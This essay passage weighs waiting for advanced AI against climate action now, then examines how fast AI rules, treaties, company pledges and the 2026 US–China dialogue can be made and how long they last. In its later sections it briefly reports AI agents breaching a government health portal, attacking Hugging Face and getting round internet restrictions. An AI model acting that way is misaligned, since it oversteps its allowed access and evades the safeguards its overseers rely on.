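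Schmidt was also talking only about limits on AI. Someone could accept his bet, let companies build as many data centres as they like, and still want governments to close coal plants.

### Schroeder's deadline

The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder had answered this kind of argument by mid-2008, in *No time for the singularity*. He was willing to assume that computers would surpass human intelligence within about 25 years and then help turn the Earth into a paradise, but he argued that this would be too late. If people had not solved the climate problem within a decade, AI could not help them, because "no amount of godlike thinking can reverse the irreversible". He thought people should plan to solve it with existing technology, such as wind power.

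*End of the Week, End of the World*, a post on the website of the science-fiction game Eclipse Phase, discusses his article and includes a short scene in which a lonely AI becomes superintelligent in the world's last research laboratory. It announces that it knows the answer just as a starving rioter pulls the plug. Vinge similarly worried that environmental stress could help prevent the Singularity.

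The futurist Jamais Cascio discussed Schroeder's article in June 2008 and argued that the Singularity is not a sustainability strategy. His claim is easier to defend than Schroeder's deadline because it requires only that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive or what it will be able to do.

Schroeder's decade ended around 2018, when climate change was unsolved but could still be limited. He also feared a large release of methane from the seabed, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has since judged this very unlikely to make a noticeable difference this century. There doesn't seem to be a single date after which action is useless. Every tonne of emissions adds to the harm, so people who want to wait need to know how much more harm each year of waiting would cause.

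### What ten years of waiting adds

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that warming depends on the total amount people have ever emitted. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People now emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, so ten years at this rate gives:

- 40 billion × 10 = 400 billion tonnes
- 0.4 × 0.45°C = 0.18°C

If AI never makes emission cuts any easier, postponing them by ten years would add 400 billion tonnes of emissions. If people reduced emissions to zero in a straight line over 30 years, they would emit another 600 billion tonnes. If they first waited ten years with emissions at their current level and then followed the same path, they would emit 1,000 billion.

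Waiting does less harm if AI arrives after ten years and speeds up emissions cuts. But AI would also speed up the cuts for people who had started early, and they would have less left to do. The table compares waiting with starting early.

| What AI does after ten years | Emissions if cuts start now (billion tonnes) | Emissions if people wait (billion tonnes) | Extra warming from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
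| Nothing | 600 | 1,000 | 0.18°C |
| Makes cuts three times as fast | About 420 | 600 | 0.08°C |
| Ends emissions immediately | About 330 | 400 | 0.03°C |

Waiting for advanced AI before cutting emissions is a fairly small mistake if the AI arrives soon and is extremely effective at speeding up the cuts. If it arrives in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast, and does not speed up the cuts, waiting adds about 0.43°C of warming.

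In the DICE model, an extra 0.18°C costs about 0.2% of world output a year when warming is near 1.5°C and about 0.4% near 3°C. If AI raised growth by even one percentage point, the world would make up the loss within months. This is probably the best economic argument for waiting.

But this depends heavily on DICE's estimate of climate damage. *Balancing Growth in a Warming World*, a theoretical study of climate policy that doesn't deal with AI, finds that if damages are low, the best policy allows between 3 and 8°C of warming per century and improves welfare by only 1%. If damages are high, the best policy keeps the temperature below a cap, and the economy grows faster than it would without any policy. Published damage estimates are spread across both cases, so economists can't yet say which one applies.

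### The price of removing carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide would be more like debt if people could remove it later at a reasonable price. Removing 400 billion tonnes would cost $40 trillion at $100 a tonne, or $120 trillion at $300 a tonne, which is roughly the world's annual economic output. Companies that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air now charge several hundred dollars a tonne or more.

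How cheap removal has to become depends on what people could do instead. In DICE, a tonne emitted in 2025 eventually does $84 of damage if climate policy stays weak, so a cut that costs less than $84 is worth making. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that AI brings the price of removal down to $30 within ten years, and that otherwise nobody ever removes the tonne. At 3% interest, $30 in ten years is worth about $22 today. The average cost of emitting the tonne is then:

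0.7 × $22 + 0.3 × $84 ≈ $41

On these numbers, confidence in AI halves the price worth paying for a cut, much as the discount formula reduces the value of other slow work. Any cut that costs less than $41 is worth making now. Even someone certain that removal will cost $30 should make the cuts that cost less than $22. The true limits are a little higher because the calculation ignores the harm the tonne does before anyone removes it.

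Energy also limits how cheap direct capture can become. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, and separating a tonne of it takes roughly 120 kilowatt-hours even with a perfect machine. For 400 billion tonnes, or ten years of emissions, that minimum comes to 48,000 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* implies that the world will use about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, so removing those emissions would take at least a year and a half of the world's electricity at that rate.

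Present machines for removing carbon dioxide need more than ten times the minimum energy, counting heat as well as electricity. At 1,500 kilowatt-hours a tonne, the job would take about 19 years of the world's electricity. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy alone would cost $45 a tonne, which rules out removal at $30. A perfect machine would use less than $4 of energy a tonne. It is therefore physically possible for AI to make removal far cheaper, but only through much better machines or much cheaper energy. Someone would still have to build the machines and store the gas. Planting trees or spreading crushed rock that absorbs carbon dioxide needs less energy, but a lot of land or mining.

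### Losses that removal cannot reverse

Removing carbon dioxide can lower the temperature again, but it can't bring back people who have died in heatwaves or floods. AI might one day recreate some extinct animals, but only if someone had collected and stored their tissue, and the animals would also need a habitat.

Some parts of the climate system have tipping points, levels of warming beyond which a change keeps going by itself. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on these in the journal *Science*. Their estimates include:

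| System | Warming that triggers collapse: best estimate (range) | Time the collapse takes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2°C) | About 10 years |
| Subpolar gyre in the North Atlantic | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8°C) | 10 years (5–50) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat to Europe | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 50 years (15–300) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6°C) | 100 years (50–200) |
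| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3°C) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |

The ice sheets could pass their tipping points very soon, but they may be among the easier things for advanced AI to help save. In 2021 Paul Ritchie and colleagues showed that a system can survive a temporary rise above its threshold if the temperature falls again quickly compared with how fast the system changes. Ice sheets melt slowly, so people might have centuries to cool the planet before most of the ice had melted, although the sea would keep rising in the meantime.

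Delay is much more dangerous for coral reefs than for the Greenland ice because reefs die within years. The IPCC expected the world to lose 70–90% of its reefs at 1.5°C of warming and over 99% at 2°C, so there may be few left to save even if AI arrives in the 2030s. A decade of waiting would add 0.08 to 0.18°C, which could matter more to the surviving reefs than to the ice.

The timing of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation is harder to judge. In a 2023 statistical study, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would most likely collapse around the middle of this century, but other scientists doubt that the temperature records they used are good enough to predict a date. If the Ditlevsens are right, the collapse could begin soon after advanced AI arrives, or before it if the later AI forecasts are correct. It would disrupt farming and politics in Europe while governments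 were trying to manage the technology.

Cooling the planet artificially might keep temperatures below some of the thresholds while people wait for advanced AI. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, probably at low cost, to imitate the effect of a large volcanic eruption. But the particles fall out within a year or two, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war stopped the flights after decades of further emissions, most of the postponed warming would arrive within a few years. The particles also wouldn't reduce the acidity of the oceans, which damages reefs too.

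### What intelligence can speed up

AI should help most with discovery. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an IEA estimate that almost half of the emission cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. It also describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind AI tool that identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had previously found. Some of these might lead to better batteries or solar cells, but chemists still have to make the materials, check that they work and test how they age.

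The rest of the emissions cuts depend on technologies that companies already sell, such as wind turbines and electric cars. Better research can make them cheaper, but the main task is to build and install enough of them. If a power plant takes five years to design, three to get approved and four to build, an AI that designs it instantly shortens the project from twelve years to seven.

AI companies' own projects show how slow the remaining steps can be. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. These companies have ample money and the best AI, but developers still have to wait for grid connections, gas turbines and chips. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. Some American developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas, but to make the supply reliable they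 would have to install 30–70% more capacity than they need, and turbines are scarce.

More advanced AI could ease some of these shortages. It might find substitutes for scarce materials, and robots might build factories much faster than people can. But making the first generation of robots would require today's mines, ports and power stations, and would take time and produce emissions.

It is even less clear that AI could speed up public consent. An AI can survey a route for a power line and complete the paperwork in an afternoon, but the people who live along the route can still object, appeal or vote against it. The IEA notes that communities are already resisting data centres. Governments could remove the right to object, and some might in an emergency, but that would be a political choice rather than a technical advance.

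### AI's emissions and savings so far

The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when it would be about 3% of world demand. It expects their annual emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of all emissions from electricity. Ten years of emissions at that level would add less than 0.002°C of warming. If this forecast is right, Schmidt has a point that limiting AI would do little for the climate.

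The forecast could easily be wrong, because two large trends have opposite effects on AI's energy use. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are also starting to use AI for work such as making videos or carrying out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

AI can also save energy. The IEA estimates that established uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use worldwide. To achieve this, energy companies would have to overcome a shortage of digital skills and share far more data. The IEA also estimates that if AI makes the economy grow faster, world energy demand in 2035 will be 1–4% higher than otherwise, so the savings and the extra demand could roughly cancel out. It expects energy policy and technology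 to affect demand much more than growth from AI.

Stern and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate how much AI could reduce annual emissions by 2035 in three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases:

| Sector | How AI helps | Annual cut by 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Better grid management gets up to 20% more power from wind and solar plants | 1.8 |
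| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins taste better and perhaps cost no more | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | People share more journeys, and electric cars become cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

Data centres would add only an estimated 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions a year, even counting all uses of AI. The net saving would be 1.6 to 5.0 billion tonnes a year.

Meat and dairy account for most of the range in the savings. At the top of the range, alternative proteins take 27–50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8–14% without AI. That seems very hard in nine years, because many people would have to change what they eat and companies would have to build the factories to supply them. The electricity figure also assumes that grid operators adopt AI widely and that it works as well as hoped.

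Stern and colleagues left out AI's effects on economic growth and on high-emission industries. They also left out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. If AI makes car journeys cheaper, for example, people may travel further. The study's stated aim was to measure potential savings, so its result doesn't show that AI will reduce emissions overall. Even if AI delivered all of these savings, it would close only 36% of the gap between expected emissions in these sectors and an ambitious climate path.

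### Climate policy in a fast-growing economy

Economists have done little work on how very fast growth from AI would affect the climate, a gap that Ye and colleagues call surprising. They added an AI industry to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate. In their version, more AI output lets machines do a larger share of the work and speeds up innovation, although new ideas become harder to find. AI also lowers emissions per unit of output. Ye and colleagues set this reduction at 3 billion tonnes a year in 2035, midway between the estimate by Stern and colleagues and an earlier one from the IEA.

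In the model, AI also helps people adapt to climate change, for example through better flood warnings. Ye and colleagues estimate that AI could reduce the damage caused by 3°C of warming from 3.12% of output to as little as 1.81%, and they assume that half of this reduction will occur by 2050.

They compare a future in which AI is about as important as earlier computers were with one in which it resembles an industrial revolution. The first three rows of the table assume weak climate policy, with an average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year.

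| | DICE without the AI industry | AI like earlier computers | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs, with weak policy | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | – | 3.6% | 1.1% |

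Faster growth makes the climate problem worse in both futures, and it could also make each tonne of emissions more harmful. With weak policy and an industrial revolution, a tonne emitted in 2050 does $425 of damage, compared with $166 in the standard DICE model. If the growth came without cheap carbon removal, postponing emissions cuts would have been a mistake. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth is likely to increase environmental harm.

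People who favour waiting can reply that the model leaves out AI making ordinary emission cuts cheaper, which is what they hope for, beyond the savings that Ye and colleagues assume come free. To cancel the rest of its emissions in the fast case, AI would have to lower the carbon intensity of the world economy (emissions per unit of output) by about 90%. Ye and colleagues compare this to going from Pakistan's level to Sweden's, and say that a similar fall took Sweden 26 years. They think such a fall is probably unrealistic, but someone who expects superintelligence may disagree.

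The model also doesn't cover a Singularity. Its fastest growth, reached only in 2100, is 4.1% per person, less than half of the 10% that Amodei has described. The model can't show whether much faster growth would raise emissions further before anyone replaced the world's power plants, or spread cheap clean energy within a few years.

Some of the results support somewhat weaker emissions cuts at first, but a carbon tax close to zero would still be a mistake. If AI brings an industrial revolution, the best tax is lower than in ordinary DICE over the next few decades and higher later. By 2100 it is $557 a tonne instead of $356, and emissions have to reach zero. If AI only resembles earlier computers, the best tax in 2050 is about a fifth lower than without AI, because people are better protected.

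Ye and colleagues also find that climate policy makes AI a better investment, because climate damage would otherwise destroy part of what AI produces. In the fast case, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 5.1% with weak climate policy and 12.7% if governments keep warming below 2°C. This counts against the idea that people have to choose between developing AI and protecting the climate.

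### Which climate measures keep their value

An early arrival of advanced AI reduces the value of laboratory research that would produce a better battery or carbon-capture material only in the 2040s, since AI might find an equally good one sooner. It also weakens the case for very expensive emission cuts, such as those costing several hundred dollars a tonne with no other benefit. Sea walls designed for the water levels of 2100 can probably wait, because the sea rises slowly and the walls may be cheaper to build later.

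Measures that help within a few years, such as cooling centres, flood warnings and drought-tolerant crops, keep nearly all their value. So does closing a coal plant, because its smoke harms people nearby now. Protecting forests and storing tissue from endangered animals also keep their value, because later technology can't easily replace what is lost.

Power lines and clean power stations take a long time to build, but they may become more valuable if advanced AI arrives early. AI companies already need more electricity than they can get, and if AI makes clean technology much cheaper, people will need grids to connect it to. Laws that make these projects easier to build while still giving residents a fair hearing may also become more valuable, since AI may not be able to shorten the approval process later.

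Denkenberger's advice to move from cutting emissions to adaptation is therefore right for the most expensive cuts but goes too far for the cheap ones. Governments can also choose policies that are easy to reverse, such as a carbon tax, which they can lower if carbon removal becomes cheap. A coal plant that opens this year is harder to reverse, because it may run for forty years unless someone pays to close it.

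Evidence of better carbon removal would most strengthen the case for waiting, such as a company removing millions of tonnes a year for less than $50 a tonne, or AI-designed machines that need 500 kilowatt-hours a tonne instead of 1,500. The time between approving a power line and switching it on would be just as informative, because it would show whether AI is speeding up construction as well as research. If AI doubled the pace of research for several years but neither carbon removal nor construction times improved much, there would be little reason to expect emissions cuts to become three times as fast after advanced AI arrives. Each decade of waiting would then add closer to 0.18°C of warming than 0.03°C.

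## Whether rules and institutions built early will last

Advanced AI might help people pay off a debt or remove carbon dioxide after it arrives, but a safety rule for its developers is little use if it comes a year late. In the formula for later benefits, arrival ends or reduces a benefit. But a rule on how companies test dangerous models does most of its good around the time of arrival, so it has to be in force by then.

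An earlier date for advanced AI raises the value of rules that governments can finish quickly and lowers the value of slower reforms. If a legislature rejects a bill in 2027 and advanced AI arrives in 2038, the bill's supporters can try again several times. If AI arrives in 2030, they may get only one more attempt, so winning the vote in 2027 matters much more. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a law that is ready by January 2029 is three times as likely to be in force before AI arrives as one that is ready by January 2037.

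If advanced AI arrives late, the difficulty is that the rule has to survive until then. Suppose a law takes effect in January 2028, and each year there is a 10% chance that politicians repeal it or make it useless. It has an 81% chance of lasting until January 2030 (0.9²) but only a 35% chance of lasting until January 2038 (0.9¹⁰). Later governments might also improve it. Durability therefore matters more than speed if AI arrives late, and less if it arrives early.

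### How long rules take to make

The table lists one or two real examples of each kind of measure and shows when people would finish if they started in January 2027 and took as long as the original did.

| Measure | Example | Time taken | Finished by | In time for January 2030? | In time for January 2038? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Hiring a safety auditor under the White House accord, September to December 2026 | 3 months | April 2027 | Yes | Yes |
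| State law | New York's frontier AI law, March 2025 to January 2027 | 22 months | November 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Large regulatory law | The EU's rules for high-risk AI, April 2021 to December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | August 2033 | No | Yes |
| International agency | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), December 1953 to July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | August 2030 | No | Yes |
| Fast treaty | The Outer Space Treaty, June 1966 to October 1967 | 16 months | May 2028 | Yes | Yes |
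| Slow treaty | The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1980 to 1997 | 17 years | 2044 | No | No |

Some treaties were among the fastest of these measures and others among the slowest, so how much people already agree matters more than the kind of measure. The figure for the Outer Space Treaty also understates how long it took, because it counts from when the US and the Soviet Union submitted drafts, and the UN General Assembly had already adopted most of the principles in 1963. Governments that want a fast treaty on AI in a crisis would need to do similar groundwork beforehand.

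An institution may also need years of practice before it works well. The IAEA opened in 1957, but it discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then gave its inspectors wider powers. An AI inspectorate that opened a few months before advanced AI arrived would have no time to learn from a failure like that.

These lead times would be a bigger problem during an intelligence explosion. In the compressed century described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, governments would have had less than eight months to found the UN, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the EU. Diplomats probably can't work that fast. If they still took their usual 16 months over a treaty while technology advanced ten times as fast, the equivalent of more than 13 years of technical change would occur between the first draft and the final text.

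### The Collingridge dilemma

Even people who have enough time may not know what rules to make. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

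Leaded petrol is a good example. Engineers started adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Some doctors objected at once, but they couldn't show how much harm small doses would do. By the time the evidence was strong, oil companies had built their refineries around lead and carmakers had designed engines that needed it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021, about a century after the first sale.

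The EU's AI Act shows that rules written early can miss later changes in the technology. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI by its use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and barely covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add rules for such models late in the process. Under these rules, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Companies then found that they could also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer, which the training figure doesn't count.

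Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct once they learn more. The AI Act partly follows this advice, since the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is another good early choice, because it is useful whichever harm turns out to matter and it gives regulators knowledge they lack. But lobbyists can easily weaken a rule that is easy to change. Correction also doesn't help if the first serious mistake can't be undone, such as losing control of a superintelligence.

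AI is probably also past the stage where control is easy. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order set the review at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Although the review was voluntary, Politico called the change a victory for the industry. In the US, at least, both halves of the dilemma now apply at once, because the companies are already powerful enough to resist even mild rules while regulators are still unsure what advanced AI will be able to do.

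### How much the Outer Space Treaty constrained states

The Outer Space Treaty is the best-known case of governments making rules for a technology before they knew much about its uses. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes, and bars countries from claiming territory in space. More than 110 countries have joined. It came into force two years before anyone walked on the Moon, so the rival superpowers agreed to it when neither could be sure of landing first.

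The treaty has lasted, but it's harder to say how much it has changed what states do. As far as anyone knows, no country has kept a nuclear weapon in orbit. The superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban, though, because missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The Soviet Union also got around the ban by deploying a missile that could send a nuclear warhead part of the way round the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. American officials accepted that this did not break the treaty.

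The ban may now face a harder test, because in 2024 the US said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a UN resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty never prohibited ordinary weapons in orbit or attacks on satellites from the ground, and the US, China, India and Russia have all destroyed their own satellites in tests.

Space mining is the best evidence of what happens when something a treaty covers becomes valuable. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate the Moon, but doesn't clearly say whether a company can own what it digs up there. In 1979 the UN adopted a second treaty, the Moon Agreement, which called for an international system to govern mining and share the benefits. Fewer than 20 countries joined, and the US, Russia and China were not among them. In 2015 the US passed a law that lets its companies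 own the resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this with fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. That is a reasonable reading of the treaty, but it also favors countries that can reach the Moon.

The rule against territorial claims has held up better. The US planted a flag on the Moon in 1969 but claimed no territory, and no government has since tried to annex part of the Moon. An early rule can evidently settle a question for decades if it is clear and nobody has much to gain yet from breaking it. Where the text was vague, states waited until they had something to gain and then interpreted it in their own favour.

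The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is only moderately encouraging for AI. It restricted things that no company was selling at the time, while AI companies already earn a great deal from the systems that a treaty would limit. Governments can also track objects in orbit from the ground, but they can't tell from outside a data centre what its owner is training. The treaty is better evidence for making early rules about things that aren't yet worth anything, such as claims to distant stars, than for expecting a vague promise about superintelligence to hold.

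### Pledges and laws in 2026

Several of the early rules for AI have already come under pressure.

| Measure | Does it bind? | When it takes effect | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | No, Anthropic could rewrite it | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Yes | December 2027 and August 2028 | The EU postponed them by 16 and 12 months |
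| New York's frontier AI law | Yes | January 2027 | It passed with much lower fines, and the federal government may challenge it |
| White House accord | No | First deadline on 31 December 2026 | No serious test yet |
| US–China AI dialogue | No | First meeting in September 2026 | Talks continued despite new US chip controls |

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect 29 months later, on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company can adopt a policy within weeks, which makes company policies attractive if advanced AI is close. But it can abandon a policy just as quickly, and competition gives it a reason to do so when keeping the policy would put it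 at a disadvantage.

The EU's duties on AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, lending and medical devices, are law, so no company can drop them, but legislators still postponed them. The first duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the law delaying them took effect on 27 July. The Commission had proposed the delay the previous November, so postponing this important part of the AI Act took about eight months, compared with more than three years to pass the Act.

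The delay had a practical justification, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. But the late standards also support the worry about lead times. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, the rules for products such as medical devices will have had less than two years to work.

New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, so the fines alone will not change its plans. The reporting duty may matter more, because a company that hides an incident also risks a scandal if someone reveals it.

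The law could still be overturned before it has much effect. According to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, a federal order of December 2025 set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, and linked that review to federal grants. The following month, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force could also challenge the frontier AI law in Illinois. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress. Meanwhile, states that fear losing grants may choose not to pass or enforce such laws.

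### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new preferred term for artificial intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent outside evaluator, and has a board committee oversee the other three layers.

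The companies have since agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries a Reuters report that officials met them on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditor would be hired within three months of signature, which is very fast compared with most laws.

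Nobody can enforce any of this, however. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor, give it little access and still meet the deadline. The signatories are supposed to develop shared standards, but these will be weak if each company can block whatever it dislikes.

The accord might still lead to stronger rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, because the companies have paid most of the cost and may want their rivals to pay it too. But Congress could also treat the accord as a reason not to legislate. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence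 Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it. Its recommendations should give some idea of which way the government is leaning.

### The US–China dialogue

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September during trade talks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

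The planned US-China AI incident channel will be useful only if each government hears about incidents in its own country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thinks a likely reason for one to alert the other would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This is a realistic worry, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there.

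New York's law creates this kind of reporting duty. If the Justice Department got such laws struck down and Congress didn't replace them, the government would lose part of what it needs for its own agreement with China. A federal reporting law would solve the problem better than a collection of state laws, but Congress would have to pass it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, put the next round of the AI dialogue on the 27th. The talks continued during the dispute over chips, which is some evidence that they will last.

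The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks and became public when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned it on television. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is technically taking part in the decision.

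These arrangements depend heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi there would never be trouble while the two of them were in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, before Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI. The dialogue also began inside the trade talks, so it could be interrupted if the trade truce, which comes up for renewal in January 2027, collapses. A written agreement with its own technical staff would be more likely to survive a change of president. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, doubts that the present relationship can support much more than it has produced so far.

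### Slowing development to gain time

If governments can't make rules faster, companies could build AI more slowly. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for a slower pace, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei made a similar case in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for an extra year or two. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries.

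An extra year before advanced AI arrives could make a difference to some projects. An agency that took as long to create as the IAEA would open in August 2030, seven months too late if AI arrived in January 2030 but in good time if it arrived in January 2031. A law on the EU's timetable would still be more than two years late. To gain the extra year by stretching three years of development into four, every leading company would have to work at three-quarters of its present speed throughout.

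The pauses so far have been much smaller. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, about 1% of three years. It announced a wider pause in September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and said it would resume when it was confident in new safeguards. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. These pauses gave engineers time to repair particular faults but did not give governments time to write laws, which was never their purpose. They show that companies can stop valuable work when they are alarmed enough, and Anthropic did so months after it dropped its pledge.

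The main objection to a voluntary slowdown is that rivals would continue. A company that pauses alone can delay advanced AI by no more than the length of its lead. If OpenAI were three months ahead of everyone else and paused for a year, another company would get there first, and advanced AI would arrive at most three months later. Anthropic's new condition for pausing therefore makes sense for a single company. But if all the leading companies adopt it and none has a significant lead, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did. Only an agreement or a law that covers them all can solve this.

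The same reasoning applies to countries. McGuire thinks China is behind the US but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the American lead and give the US more time to slow down safely, but they might also persuade China that talk of safety is meant to keep it behind. The American government doesn't seem inclined to use its lead to slow down. VOA reports that Trump opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027.

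A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits, and people would die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year; suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to about 30 million more deaths in the end, even if new treatments took years to reach patients, because every later improvement would also come a year later. That is about 0.4% of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only those lives, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

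People who think the risk of extinction is 10% could easily believe that a year of careful work would reduce it by the amount required. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, because the whole risk is smaller than the required reduction. The calculation also assumes that people would use the year well. If developers simply waited, or if a less careful company took the lead, the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the risk. A slowdown is therefore easier to justify when it comes with a list of what has to be finished before development speeds up again.

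### What would show that early governance works

When a company loses nothing by following a rule, its compliance is weak evidence that the rule will hold. The most convincing evidence would be a company giving up something valuable only because a rule required it. OpenAI's pauses don't meet this standard, since OpenAI chose them itself. It would be much better evidence if an auditor under the White House accord found a fault and the company postponed a profitable release until it fixed the fault, especially if the auditor published the finding and other experts could check it.

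These early measures will soon be tested. By the end of January 2027, it should be clear whether the accord's auditors are independent and what access they have. New York's law will show that it works if a company reports an incident that the public would not otherwise have heard about, or pays a fine for hiding one. If a court upholds the law against a federal challenge, other states can copy it with more confidence. In Europe, the duties due in December 2027 may begin on time, or the EU may postpone them again.

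The two governments could test the incident channel with a drill. American officials would report an imaginary accident in which an AI agent had shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, and measure how long the report took to reach someone in Beijing who could act. A real call about an embarrassing incident would be stronger evidence that the channel works. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If each could reproduce the other's results on the same model, they would have a basis for checking a more ambitious agreement later.

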